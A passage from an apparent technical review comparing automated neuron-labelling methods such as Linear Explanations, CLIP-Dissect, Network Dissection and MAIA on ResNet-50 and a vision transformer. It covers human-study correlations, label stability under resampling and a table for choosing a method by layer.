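where $\eta = 0.23$ is the error rate and $\pi$ is the probability before anyone votes. Suppose that two out of three workers say yes. If $\pi$ is 0.05 for every image, the result is only 0.15. If SigLIP has already given the image a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.97. SigLIP's opinion can thus outweigh the workers'.

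### Which methods won

The study first compared the methods automatically, using only SigLIP to detect whether each concept was present. The five best methods went on to the human study, which covered 100 neurons from ResNet-50's Layer 4 and 100 from a vision transformer, which isn't convolutional. Three workers checked 180 images for each label. The table gives average correlations for ResNet-50, with Linear Explanations limited to one concept per neuron.

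| Method | SigLIP alone | People, with SigLIP's probabilities | People, with 0.05 for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.126 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.102 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.098 |
| Linear Explanations (image labels) | 0.179 | – | – |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.101 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | – | – |
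| MILAN | 0.092 | – | – |

Linear Explanations ranked first however the study combined the votes. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to the method fitting a neuron's whole range of responses instead of only the strongest. The version that uses image labels also fits the whole range, but its results support this explanation on only one of the two networks. With SigLIP as the judge, it scored well above CLIP-Dissect on the vision transformer (0.270 against 0.185) but slightly below it on ResNet-50. The winning version chooses its labels with SigLIP, so it may have an advantage when SigLIP also helps to judge them. Without SigLIP's probabilities, its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.045 to 0.024 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

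Describe-and-Dissect easily beat CLIP-Dissect when people judged only top images, but it has no advantage in this study. One likely reason is that it describes the strongest responses too specifically to predict the weaker ones. This study also differs in covering only Layer 4 and in replacing GPT-3.5 in Describe-and-Dissect with the open model Llama 3.1. MAIA's labels were inconsistent even though it used GPT-4o. It gave the best label for one neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity".

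All the correlations are low. No ResNet-50 neuron had a very high correlation, probably because many of these neurons are polysemantic. One, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. The workers also often disagreed with one another.

The study provides little evidence about the value of location because it averages each activation map before calculating the correlation. Averaging is reasonable in Layer 4, where the network also averages the maps, but it means that a label that correctly names a small part doesn't score higher for matching where the neuron activates.

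A separate test used the labels to find neurons that could recognise new categories. For each category, it took the Layer 4 neuron with the most similar label and measured how well that neuron's response picked out the right images. Linear Explanations had the highest average AUC on all three image collections, though on scenes it was only 0.001 ahead of CLIP-Dissect.

Network Dissection's poor result may be due to its vocabulary. Oikarinen and colleagues note that Broden lacks the animal species needed to describe late neurons in a network trained on ImageNet. They caution that mask-based methods might do better on lower layers or on networks trained on scenes. SAND's results fit this, since Network Dissection matched CLIP-Dissect in Layer 1 but did worse in Layer 4.

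### Stability when the images change

Yan and colleagues compared how often Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect return the same label when the probing images change. They used the resampling step of Bootstrap Explanation and recorded how often each neuron got its most common label and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs. They used Broden's images and concepts for both methods to make the comparison fairer.

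| Network | Most common label: Network Dissection | Most common label: CLIP-Dissect | Labels for 90% of runs: Network Dissection | Labels for 90% of runs: CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |
| Vision transformer | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |

Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, and Yan and colleagues suggest this may be because it uses location. But it also used location on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect there, so using location isn't enough by itself to make labels stable.

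The number of images each method uses could also explain the result on ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect normally relies on a neuron's top 100 images. A resampled set leaves out about 37% of the original images, so it omits around 37 of those 100 and counts some of the others more than once. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of all values in the activation maps. For 10,000 images in Layer 4, that is 2,450 values, usually spread over many more than 100 images, so losing some of them matters less.

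The source of the concept scores may matter too. Broden's human labels are fixed yes-or-no decisions, while CLIP may give "sea" and "water" almost equal scores, so a small change in the images can reverse their order. Network Dissection also rules out concepts that cover too much or too little of the images, which leaves fewer labels to switch between. An experiment could isolate the effect of location by running Network Dissection with the same human labels but without positions, and comparing its stability with the original's.

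Network Dissection was most stable on the vision transformer, but in *Beyond Top Activations* its labels for a similar layer of such a network, where it had no real activation maps, had an average correlation of only 0.034. CLIP-Dissect's instability is sometimes harmless. With probing sets of different sizes, one ResNet-50 neuron got the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", which all suggest writing on display.

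### Choosing a method

The evidence is strongest for Layer 4, where people have tested labels on more than the top images. For earlier layers, the choice of method is based on SAND's test, the published errors and what each method can detect in principle. Most of the running times below are estimates from *Beyond Top Activations* for all 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's Layer 4 on one graphics card.

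| Layer and concept | Annotation available | Method | Approximate cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution and Layer 1: colours | Pixel masks | Network Dissection | 1 hour | Rejects colours that cover too much of the images |
| First convolution and Layer 1: textures and patterns | None | SAND, with plain patterns added to the probing set | CLIP must process masked images for every neuron | The visible fragments may be too small for CLIP |
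| Layers 2 and 3: materials and parts | Pixel masks | Network Dissection | 1 hour | The right word may be missing from Broden |
| Layers 2 and 3: parts that Broden lacks | None | Open-vocabulary masks, with a separate search for parts | 8 days | Errors in the generated masks |
| Layer 4: objects and scenes | None | Linear Explanations with SigLIP | 1 hour | Ignores position |
| Layer 4: objects and scenes | Labels for whole images | INVERT | 1 hour | Favours narrow labels |
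| Any layer: short phrases for the top images | None | Describe-and-Dissect | 55 hours | May not describe weaker responses |
| Any layer: a quick first pass | None | CLIP-Dissect | 5 minutes | Names the object instead of its colour, texture or part |
| Any layer: a few important neurons with co-occurring concepts | None | MAIA, or images edited by hand | 7 minutes and $0.65 per neuron for MAIA | The agent may settle on a label too early |
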